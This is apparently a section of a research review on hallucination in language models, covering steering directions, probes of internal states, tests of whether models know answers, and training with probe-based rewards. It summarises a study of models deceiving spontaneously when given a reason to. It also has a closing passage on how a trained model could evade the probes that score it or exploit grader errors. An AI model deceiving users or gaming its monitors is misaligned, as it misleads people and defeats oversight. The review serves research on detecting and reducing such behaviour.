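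Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared false answers given with and without an instruction in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a situation and stated the relevant fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to deceive. Luikham computed a direction for fabrication from each kind of prompt, using the last token before the response, and added each direction to both kinds. Another language model scored the responses for fabrication from 0 to 100:

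| Direction added | Prompts with only a reason to deceive | Prompts with an instruction to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| From instructed fabrication | 84.8 | 78.3 |
| From spontaneous fabrication | 45.9 | 22.4 |

The direction from instructed fabrication was more effective even on prompts without an instruction. Subtracting it also made the model honest in about 97% of the cases where it had fabricated spontaneously, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions. The 35% for random directions shows how easily a disturbance can stop this kind of fabrication. These percentages are based on few cases, probably 29.

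However, the two kinds of fabrication looked quite different inside the model. Their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 at the last token before the response, where Luikham took the steering directions, although the similarity was 0.52, far above chance, over the tokens of the response. A probe trained to tell instructed fabrications from omissions and honest answers identified all the instructed fabrications in the test set but only 16% of the spontaneous ones. Probes that only distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones transferred better, with a balanced accuracy of 89%.

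A direction taken from instructed fabrication can thus control spontaneous fabrication without describing it well. This resembles the objection to the hallucination vector, but the comparison is imperfect. Luikham's model always had the correct fact in its prompt, so its false answers were deceptive, whereas a model that invents a birthday may have no correct date to conceal.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide some indirect evidence that steered and natural hallucinations overlap. They wanted to estimate how often an unsteered model hallucinates without collecting thousands of its responses. They therefore sampled from a steered version, which hallucinates more often, and corrected for the steering by weighting each response:

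weight = probability under the unsteered model ÷ probability under the steered model

Suppose the unsteered model invents an answer 2% of the time and the steered one 40% of the time. If steering raises the probability of every invented answer by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. About 40 of every 100 steered responses will be inventions, and together they count as 40 × 0.05 = 2, which gives the correct estimate of 2%. If steering instead produced inventions that the unsteered model would almost never write, their weights would be close to zero and the estimate would be unreliable.

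Angell and colleagues tested the method with the hallucination vector on 20 leading questions in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At every sample size, it estimated the hallucination rate at least as accurately as ordinary sampling did. The unsteered models would therefore also produce some of the steered models' inventions. But the researchers could mix the steered and unsteered models' probabilities, or switch to the unsteered model after the first few tokens, and they chose the settings that gave the most reliable estimates. These adjustments may explain the overlap as much as the vector does.

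Similar output would not prove a similar cause. Venkatesh and Kurapath examine this problem in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026). A steering vector is non-identifiable if other vectors could produce the same behaviour. In the toy model, adding 3 to familiarity, subtracting 3 from unfamiliarity and adding 3 to the instruction to invent all give the same score, so an observer who saw only the answers could not tell which edit had been made.

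### An axis for agreeing and disagreeing

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen 2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They never told the model to invent anything. They computed the direction along which its activity varied most from one statement to another. At layer 28 of 48, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice.

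Steering along the axis also changed how positively the model rated news headlines and made it prefer words such as "correct" to words such as "incorrect". Steering had no clear effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana", so it did not simply favour one of the two options.

Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis because they believe it represents both what the model considers good and what it accepts as true. They computed a second axis from true and false claims about the order of letters in the alphabet. The claims' positions along the two axes had a correlation of 0.995, but the axes themselves had a correlation of only 0.64, so they overlap but are not the same.

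The axis seems to reflect a model's answers more than the truth. In Gemma 2 9B, an axis computed from the alphabet claims predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 1.0, but which claims were true with an AUROC of only 0.71. The model's answers were right 51% of the time.

Lu and colleagues asked the models for an explanation followed by an answer, to see whether steering changed both. One task was to judge whether one word comes before another alphabetically. When they steered Qwen 2.5 14B towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house", it generated the explanation that "i" comes before "h" and then accepted the claim. They call this a coherent hallucination, meaning that the explanation is false but supports the answer.

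They estimated how steering changed the odds of a coherent hallucination relative to a sound explanation. Their regression coefficients imply that, compared with no steering, full steering against the truth multiplied these odds by about 11 on the alphabet task and 19 on general factual questions. The effect on factual questions appeared in all eight models they tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and it did not weaken with model size.

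Steering can therefore make a model give false reasons for a judgement. The model wrote its explanation before its answer, so it was not just defending an answer it had already written. It also did not always use false statements to support the wrong answer. On a question about toads and frogs, it listed differences between the two animals when steered towards the wrong answer, and described how they are related when steered towards the right one. In other cases, the model gave a correct explanation and then an answer that contradicted it. Full steering against the truth made such contradictions about 15 times as likely relative to a sound explanation. Those responses resemble a control failure, though one caused by the edit.

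The same pattern appeared in a more open-ended task, in which the researchers asked the model to evaluate debatable statements, some of them about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. When the model was fully steered towards opposing the statements, 67% of its arguments were sound, compared with 37% when it was fully steered towards supporting them. The difference may arise partly because fewer facts support a conspiracy theory.

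Lu and colleagues present the axis as a mechanism for hallucination, but their experiments cover only a limited part of the problem. The models usually had the information they needed, so their false explanations were hallucinations but mostly not fabrications. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 14B correctly answered 95% of the alphabet questions and 83% of the factual ones. Every task also gave the model a claim to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues predict that the axis will have little influence on questions that don't call for a verdict, such as what 3 plus 8 equals. Asking which sport an unknown person plays doesn't call for a verdict either. The axis may help explain why a model argues for a false premise it has accepted, which is close to over-compliance, but it is less likely to explain an invented biography.

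### Moving internal states towards those of false answers

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose that the internal states behind some kinds of false answer collect in particular regions, which then trap the model's later computation. To test whether entering such a region causes hallucination, they computed the average state for false answers and moved the states for correct answers towards it:

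new state = (1 − α) × state for a correct answer + α × average state for false answers

At α = 0 the state is unchanged, and at α = 1 it is replaced by the average state for false answers. A classifier trained to distinguish states for correct answers from states for false ones then estimated the probability that each new state belonged to a false answer. In a second version of the test, the researchers added the direction from correct to false answers to the models' internal states during text generation. They report that this raised the probability of hallucination, and they compared its effect with that of adding a random direction or one at right angles to the original.

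These controls are sensible but uninformative, because the probability came from the classifier's reading of the internal state and nobody checked whether the text was false. Suppose correct answers lie around 0 on a line, false ones lie around 10, and the classifier's boundary is at 5. Moving a state from 0 to 10 will raise the classifier's probability whatever the model then writes. Moving it at right angles to the line leaves it near 0, so the change will seem harmless even if it makes the answer false. The intervention shows that the chosen direction affects the classifier, which the researchers had trained on the same distinction, but not that it makes a model state more falsehoods. The second version also used only five prompts.

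## Errors made with knowledge or with confidence

A language model can give a wrong answer to a question it usually answers correctly, and it can give a false answer with high confidence. Neither error is easy to explain as a failure to detect that the model lacks the answer. If the model has the answer, an internal signal that it can answer is accurate, and abstaining would withhold an answer it could have given. If a false answer comes from a strong association, the model's internal activity can look much like it does for a correct answer, so there is little difference for an edit to target.

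### Testing whether a model has the answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model had the right answer and by how certain it was of the wrong one. They tested open models from Meta, Google and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt began with three sample questions and answers.

The researchers collected six answers to each question from the model, one generated by always taking the most probable token and five sampled with some randomness. They counted the model as having the knowledge if all six matched the reference answer and as lacking it if none did. They set aside the remaining 3–5% of questions. By this test, the models had the knowledge to answer about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions.

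The test is better at establishing knowledge than at ruling it out. A model whose sampled answers are right one time in ten will get all five samples wrong 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The model can therefore occasionally retrieve some of the facts it supposedly lacks.

Certainty here means the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the first token of its answer. There are four categories, based on whether the model knows the correct answer and whether it is certain of the answer it gives. In the table, the wrong answers about Greenland and the Java Trench come from the study, but the probabilities and the other two examples are hypothetical.

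| Has the answer | Certainty | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Certainty misalignment | A model that normally gives the polar bear as Greenland's national animal answers "Arctic fox" with a probability of 95% |
| Yes | Low | Hesitation | A model that normally places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean answers "Pacific" at 40%, with "Indian" at 35% |
| No | High | Uninformed guess | A model trained on many copies of a false story names the wrong inventor at 90% |
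| No | Low | Informed hedging | A model names Portland as an unfamiliar person's birthplace at 8%, with many other cities close behind |

An answer in the "informed hedging" category doesn't have to contain a hedge. An answer with a probability of 8% can be worded as confidently as one with a probability of 95%.

### Harmless changes to the prompt

To find errors that occur despite knowledge, Simhi and colleagues took the questions each model had answered correctly six times and asked them again with a different introduction:

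- an instruction to be truthful and accurate;
- a message in the voice of a particular persona, such as a hesitant person asking for help;
- a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a test and for whom guessing is better than not answering;
- a realistic request, which human annotators rated as neutral.

The models then got 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions and 7–14% of the Natural Questions questions wrong. After being told to be truthful, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Gemma 2 9B changed its name for a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon".

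The story about the students openly encourages guessing, but it added few errors. With it, Llama erred on 13.9% of the Natural Questions items it had the knowledge to answer, compared with 11.9% after an instruction to be truthful. Some of the errors may be due not to the introduction but to the new prompts containing one sample question instead of three.

When two models both knew the answers, they mostly erred on different questions. The Jaccard similarity between their sets of errors was only 0.09–0.16, which suggests that the questions themselves aren't the problem.

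Errors of this kind were much rarer than errors from missing knowledge. When instructed to be truthful, Llama made them in about 4% of its answers to Natural Questions, whereas it had failed all six attempts on 64% of the questions.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used a looser test of knowledge. They took wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and looked for any rewording, instruction or sampling setting that produced the right answer. With about ten rewordings per question, they found one for 62% of the errors. But Llama answered the typical question in this group correctly in only 13% of rewordings, and Gemma in 17%, so most of these questions would fail the six-answer test. The share of errors that a model makes "despite knowledge" therefore depends heavily on how reliably it must be right before it counts as knowing the answer.

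### Steering errors with and without knowledge

If a model has the right answer, an edit might recover it. To steer the model, Simhi and colleagues measured the average activity of attention heads at the last token of correct and of wrong answers, then added the difference to the 48 heads that best separated the two groups. They computed separate directions for errors made with and without knowledge, and tested them on held-out questions.

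Steering produced the correct answer for 13–21% of the TriviaQA errors models made despite knowledge, but for only 5–7% of those made without it. The gap was widest in Gemma with realistic prompts, at 21% versus 5%. Simhi and colleagues take this as support for their test of knowledge, since steering cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The few corrections without knowledge could be lucky guesses or facts the model had learned but the test missed.

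The gap is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. Errors despite knowledge are, by definition, errors that a minor change to the prompt can cause, so a minor change to the internal state might correct them for reasons unrelated to truth. A comparison with random directions would show how many of the corrections depended on this particular direction. Steering also failed to correct about four fifths of these errors.

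Kim and colleagues found a similar gap across seven existing methods based on uncertainty. On average, these methods corrected 29.5% of the errors that some rewording could fix, but only 3.9% of the errors that persisted under every rewording.

Failed self-assessment and control failure are explanations only for cases where the model should have abstained, so neither explains errors a model makes when it knows the answer. They may also not explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy.

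### Confident errors

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by the gap between that probability and the next highest, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer still counted as certain. For the base version of Mistral 7B, measured by first-token probability, the share was 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions.

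These percentages don't establish a distinct kind of error, because any imperfect measure will leave some errors above the threshold. The same confident errors also tended to recur under different prompts, which is stronger evidence. In Mistral on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two kinds of realistic prompt had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.14 for same-sized sets of errors chosen at random. In these cases, the model may have learned both a right and a wrong answer, and the wording of the prompt may affect which it gives.

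Chat training seems to make a model's certainty less useful for detecting errors. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its errors, while the chat version assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its errors. The problem persisted in a larger model, as Gemma 2 27B made errors with at least as much certainty as the 9B version. Simhi and colleagues provoked all these errors deliberately and acknowledge that hallucinations in ordinary use may have other triggers.

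### Reading correctness from internal states

A model's output probabilities may miss an error that its internal activity reveals. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would answer it correctly. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA. When trained only on TriviaQA, it scored 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text. The researchers retrained the whole model, so its predictions may depend on information that was not readily available in the original.

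Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained classifiers on the hidden layers of language models without changing the models themselves. The classifiers distinguished true statements from false ones on topics they had not been trained on, with an average accuracy of 71–83%, depending on the model. The paper also explains how a model could write a false statement even when its internal activity indicates that the statement is false. The model produces one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones, so once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has to complete the sentence even though few completions are true.

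Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. On TriviaQA, a probe on a chat version of Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.85 at those tokens and 0.76 at the end of the question. On tasks that required different skills from the ones they were trained on, probes rarely did better than simple output probabilities.

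Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including some on which the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Those groups had a lot of room for improvement because the researchers had defined them by the model's failures, but the probe still often selected a correct answer that the model rarely gave.

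Since then, researchers have confirmed that internal states predict many errors, though sometimes only moderately well, as with the uncertainty feature in Gemma. They have also tried to find out what the probes detect. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 models, then blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words. This changed the probes' predictions for some answers but not for others. In the second group, the predictions barely changed even when the model received only its own answer, without the question.

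Probes depended on the question mainly for popular subjects, which the models answered more accurately. For obscure subjects, where fabrication is most likely, the probes more often relied on the answer alone. A probe applied to a finished answer may help detect a fabrication, but its signal appears too late to have influenced whether the model answered.

### Recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. They tested this with 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. The base version of Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of them correctly.

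The researchers sorted the errors by blocking attention from the person's name and measuring how much the next-token probabilities shifted. They measured the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. For example, if a model says Obama was born in Chicago, and blocking attention from his name makes "Chicago" much less likely, the error is associated. If a model says an unfamiliar person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, and blocking attention from her name barely changes the probabilities, the error is unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

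By layer 25, the model's internal states for different unassociated errors still resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, because little information about the particular person had reached them. Among associated errors the average was about 0.2, the same as among correct answers. This made associated errors much harder for probes to detect. In Mistral 7B, the best probe distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.92 for unassociated errors, close to the results in Llama. Checking whether repeated answers agreed also worked less well on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors.

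The sorting rule partly explains this result. Associated errors are by definition those that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, so a signal that measures that dependence will rarely single them out. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for attention but point out that they did not use their other measurements, of the states at the name and at the last token, in the sorting.

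Their probes also read the model's state before the answer. Associated errors might be easier to detect in the answer itself, where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal. However, Orgad and colleagues had trouble with a similar kind of error, in which a model consistently repeats one wrong answer. Probes trained to identify questions with this pattern reached an AUROC of only 0.59–0.67, compared with 0.84–0.90 for questions on which the model's answers varied widely.

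Kim and colleagues' results appear to conflict with this. Of the uncertainty signals they compared, those based on internal states best detected errors that persisted under every rewording, and they detected these errors better than recoverable ones. But persistent errors can include inventions about unfamiliar subjects as well as errors based on strong associations, and probes also detected such inventions well in Cheang and colleagues' experiments. The two findings are therefore compatible. Separating the persistent errors by how much they depend on the subject would be a more direct test.

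### The cost of an edit that cannot tell errors apart

A signal that has the same value for an error and a correct answer cannot be used to correct the error selectively. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Among the most popular people in Cheang and colleagues' data, Llama was correct on 52 of every 100 prompts, made associated errors on 14 and made unassociated errors on 34. Suppose an edit made the model abstain whenever a probe put the chance of an error above 50%. Applying the detection rates they report at that threshold gives:

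| Errors the probe targets | False answers removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Associated | 8 of 14 | 17 of 52 |
| Unassociated | 29 of 34 | 4 of 52 |

The edit would lose two correct answers for each associated error it removed, but it would remove about seven unassociated errors for each correct answer it lost.

The same difficulty appeared in training. Cheang and colleagues finetuned Llama to abstain on 1,000 unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had completed correctly. On new prompts, it abstained on 82% of unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also abstained on 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training directly on associated errors raised abstention on them to only 33%.

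An edit could avoid this drawback by changing which answer the model retrieves instead of whether it answers. Steering did this for some errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge. Such an edit is harder when the same association supports both true and false statements. A model that links Obama with Chicago will correctly place his law teaching there but wrongly place his birth there too. Weakening the link might correct the birthplace, but it would also risk making the answer about his teaching wrong.

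### False beliefs and failed self-assessment

A model may also give a false answer because it learned one, such as a myth repeated in its training data. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models are honest, counts a model as believing something if its answers are consistent across related questions, so a model can have a false belief in that limited sense. The proof by Kalai and colleagues does not cover these errors, because it assumes that the training data contain no errors.

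A false belief differs from failed self-assessment because the model has a stored answer, and its recall signal correctly reflects this. The signal is a poor guide to truth only because the stored answer is wrong. Restoring the signal to its usual value would change nothing, so the remedy is to change what the model has learned or to give it better information in the prompt.

The "uninformed guess" category in *HACK* covers any confident answer from a model that lacks the right one, so it can include both errors the model has learned and answers it invents. Related questions could help separate the two. A model that has learned the wrong birth year for a writer should also tend to give a matching wrong age at the writer's death, while one that invents the year should be less likely to give consistent answers.

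In experiments by Kim and colleagues, 36% of errors persisted under every rewording without any expression of uncertainty. When an added instruction allowed the model to reply "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, while the share of errors on which the model expressed doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%. Because the model sometimes abstained once the prompt allowed it, most of the persistent errors look more like guesses or control failures than firm false beliefs.

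That conclusion is tentative, because a single expression of doubt under any of the wordings was enough to reclassify an error, and the invitation might have prompted that doubt. The 4% that remained are better candidates for false beliefs. The seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed half of them on average, compared with about a third of the persistent errors when the prompt did not invite doubt.

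## Reducing hallucination through internal signals

Internal signals can help a model fabricate less. In February 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reported a 58% reduction in false claims by a Gemma model. They used probes to find doubtful claims and trained the model to correct or withdraw them. Training alone accounted for only 10 percentage points of the reduction, and most of the rest depended on running the probes while the model wrote. Earlier methods steered models towards true answers or abstaining, which sometimes reduced the number of useful answers.

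### Steering towards true answers

The best-known early attempt is by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of myths and misconceptions. For each attention head in Meta's LLaMA 7B, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each one at every token:

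new output = old output + α × σ × direction

The direction runs from the head's average activity on false answers to its average on true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activity along that direction. The chosen strength, α = 15, therefore shifted each head's activity by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

The main TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering doubled this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. In the original LLaMA, steering along the learned direction raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%. A random direction raised it only to 31.2%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the improvement.

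Some of the gain in truthfulness came from the model giving less informative answers. The reply "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, and the model gave it more often as the steering grew stronger. In Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. This implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

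The same directions also had less effect on other benchmarks, raising accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on Natural Questions and 1.5 on TriviaQA. Both tests compared the model's probabilities for a correct answer and a plausible false one, so they did not measure whether the model would decline to answer. TruthfulQA is mostly about popular falsehoods, so results on it are weak evidence about invented details of obscure people. When Simhi and colleagues later used much the same procedure on ordinary factual questions, it corrected at most about a fifth of the errors.

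In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow a passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models followed the passage more often, and their fluency, benchmark scores and ability to answer from memory held up, but they also became easier to mislead with irrelevant or deceptive passages. Goyal and Daumé reviewed a dozen earlier steering methods and benchmarks, including Inference-Time Intervention, and found almost no tests of this kind of robustness.

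### What a fair test reports

An edit can reduce false answers just by making a model answer less often. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, answers 900 of them and gets 540 right. One edit makes it abstain on half of those 900 at random, while another makes it abstain mostly on questions it would have got wrong:

| | Answered | Correct | False | False share of answers | Truthful, if abstentions count |
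|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 900 | 540 | 360 | 40% | 64% |
| Random abstention | 450 | 270 | 180 | 40% | 82% |
| Selective abstention | 450 | 400 | 50 | 11% | 95% |

Random abstention halves the number of false answers and raises truthfulness from 64% to 82%, but the remaining answers are no more reliable. Huang therefore recommends comparing methods at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). The table shows a clear difference between the two edits at 45% coverage.

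Informativeness needs its own score too, because a combined score can rise while truthfulness falls. Huang cites DoLa, a method that compares a model's word predictions at its final layer with those at an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The gain came from informativeness, which rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, while truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

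An edit can also improve net accuracy while spoiling many right answers. Suppose two edits each add a net 20 correct answers per 1,000 questions. One repairs 30 wrong answers and spoils 10 right ones, while the other repairs 220 and spoils 200. Huang proposes reporting a repair rate, the share of wrong answers that become right, and a harm rate, the share of right answers that become wrong.

A fair test must also check for lost abilities, both on unrelated benchmarks and on behaviour close to the target, preferably at several steering strengths. Inference-Time Intervention, for example, made LLaMA slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. The test must also include the usual comparison with random directions of equal size.

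A small hackathon test on medical questions shows why these controls matter. The team asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge proposed answers to multiple-choice questions and steered individual SAE features. Amplifying a feature labelled "medical imaging techniques and procedures" reduced hallucination by almost 6% from a baseline of 26%, but steering the same feature at other strengths raised the rate to as much as 75%. Another feature had been among the most useful for predicting errors, but steering it only increased them.

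The successful feature has no obvious connection to self-assessment. The team tried a range of strengths, and the best of several results tends to look good partly by chance. Without a comparison to random features, the test is weak evidence that a signal of missing knowledge caused the improvement.

### Training a model to abstain

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, report both sides of the trade-off. They sampled ten answers to each question and called a question known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They computed the difference between the model's average activity on the two groups at the last token of the question. They then calculated the state that steering would produce for each training question, with unknown questions moved further towards "unknown" and known ones further towards "known".

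They trained a single layer to produce these states by itself, so the model needed no steering afterwards. This is the reverse of preventative steering, which keeps a model from learning to produce a direction. To work on new questions, the layer must distinguish known questions from unknown ones without labels.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model gave false answers to 23.4% of new unknown questions, down from 74.4%. Its abstention rate on known questions barely changed, from 18.2% to 19.1%, but its accuracy on them fell from 91.1% to 84.3%. The original abstention rate and accuracy add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions the model answered. If so, the results per 100 questions of each kind were roughly as follows:

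| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False answers to unknown questions | 74 | 23 |
| Correct answers to known questions | 75 | 68 |
| False answers to known questions | 7 | 13 |

The training thus removed many more false answers than correct ones. Most of the lost correct answers became false answers instead of abstentions, so the training did more than make the model cautious. Yang and colleagues found that a common form of steering, applied while the model runs, reduced false answers by a similar amount but lowered accuracy on known questions more.

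Ordinary finetuning on example responses did almost as well, with a false-answer rate of 24.0% on unknown questions and an accuracy of 85.7% on known ones. The internal signal's main advantage was efficiency. With 640 training examples, the method matched or beat other kinds of finetuning that used 12,800, and it needed about a thirtieth of the computation per token.

### Using probes to score corrections

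A long biography can contain dozens of claims, only some of them false, so abstaining on the whole question is a poor remedy. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw individual claims. They used reinforcement learning, which samples several responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Checking every response with a web search would have been slow and expensive, so they used probes to score the responses.

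To train the probes, they collected Gemma's answers to about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, split each answer into about 65 checkable claims and looked them up on the web. Of about 5 million claims, it marked 65% as supported, 23% as not supported and 12% as impossible to settle. The probes learned to predict these verdicts from Gemma's internal activity. The complete process has four steps:

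1. One probe marks the tokens that make up a claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. It flags the claim if the probability is at least 70%.
2. In a separate prompt, Gemma learns that a grader has flagged the claim. It chooses whether to keep, correct or retract the claim and writes a short passage to follow it. In one case, the model had written that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, and it corrected the number to seven.
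3. Another probe scores corrections, and a fourth scores retractions. Each estimates the probability that Gemini would accept the passage as dealing with the error. The original Gemma also checks that the passage is readable and specific.
4. Reinforcement learning compares 32 responses to the same flagged claim and makes the better ones more likely.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, because a correction requires the right fact. Gemini accepted only 15% of the original Gemma's attempts to correct false claims, compared with 69% of its retractions. The researchers therefore capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65, while a good correction could earn up to 0.95 and keeping a flagged claim earned nothing. They also adjusted the rewards during training to keep retractions at about 40% of the total.

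### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the result on 999 new prompts, with Gemini again checking the claims. They divided the reduction in false claims into three parts, shown in the first three columns of figures below. The first is the reduction in false claims when the trained model writes answers without help. The second is the further reduction when each correction or retraction stays in the answer and affects what the model writes next. The third is the share of false claims that the model corrects or retracts, minus the true claims it wrongly changes.

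| Setup | Training | Effect on later text | Claims resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with probes | 0% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 10.0% | 0% | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
| The same, choosing from 32 attempts | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

In the detailed results, the original model made an average of 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8. With corrections in the text, the number fell to 9.6. The model then resolved 3.1 of those but wrongly changed 0.9 true claims, leaving a net 7.4, which is 58% below the original model's 17.5.

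Attaching the probes to the original model and inserting its corrections therefore achieves more than half of the total reduction without any training. In the last row of the table, the model wrote 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, and the software chose the most common action and then the response with the highest probe score. This extra sampling added only 1.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

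"Resolved" also overstates what happened to some of these claims, because a retracted claim remains in the answer, followed by a statement that the model is unsure of it or that it is wrong. In the final setup, the probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and failed to resolve the remaining 42%.

After training, the model also kept almost none of the true claims that a probe wrongly flagged, whereas the original model had kept 29–44% of them, depending on the run. This is unsurprising, since keeping a claim earned no reward and most flagged claims were false. But it means that the trained model depended on the probe to flag the right claims and had not become better at judging flagged claims itself.

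### Costs and side effects

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the probe scores for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, and that scoring the same responses with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the project for general readers, gives a lower cost of about $2,500 for all 360 steps. Building the probes also required Gemini to check about 5 million claims, so the method saves the most money when developers can reuse the probes.

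The trained model did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With inserted corrections, the number fell to 59.1, a drop of 7%, while false claims fell by 45%, so the number of other claims rose slightly. Some of those claims may have come from the corrections. In a blind comparison of answers without inserted corrections, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

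Scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly within a point of the original model's, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop of this size is probably not due to chance. The drop is small, but general knowledge is the ability closest to the one the researchers wanted to improve.

Inserted corrections can also disrupt an answer. In one example, the model was explaining *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case, when it inserted a statement that it was not familiar with the case. It then alternated between describing the case and withdrawing what it had written. About 3% of answers broke down in this way. Prasad and colleagues had not trained the model to continue writing after a correction, and they expect such training and a more capable model to solve the problem.

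### Did the model learn to evade the probes?

Training a model against a probe is risky if the probe reads that same model's activity. The model can then score higher by changing its activity so that false text looks true to the probe. It would still make errors, but the probe would no longer detect them.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The trained model writes a correction, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes score the copy's activity. The trained model can therefore affect its score only through the words it writes. It could still learn wording that makes the probes score a correction wrongly, which is one reason for the separate checks on readability and specificity.

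Three results suggest that evasion did not occur:

- Gemini, which did not supply rewards during training, accepted many more of the trained model's responses to false claims. Without extra sampling, the share it accepted as corrections or retractions rose from 17% to 52%.
- The probes that flag claims worked almost as well on the trained model's own activity. They caught 61% of its false claims, compared with 62% of the original model's.
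- When the software chose among 32 responses, about 55% were successful whether the scoring probes read the frozen copy or the trained model.

The test of the flagging probes was less demanding than it may seem, because training never rewarded the model for avoiding a flag. Training put more pressure on the scoring probes, but only for 360 steps and in one model. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model could learn to evade the probes with more training. Gemini provided both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so the model could have learned to exploit Gemini's errors without either test revealing it. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

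### What a reduction says about the cause

An intervention can reduce hallucination without correcting its cause. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use information that a probe can read. The model may treat a request as one that allows invention, as fiction does. Its training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts that check a fact may be too weakly connected to the parts that write the answer, which would be a control failure. The 58% reduction is compatible with all three explanations.

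The flagging probe also reads Gemma's activity across a claim the model has already written, so its signal may appear too late to have influenced the claim. A model that guesses without an internal fault could produce the same pattern.

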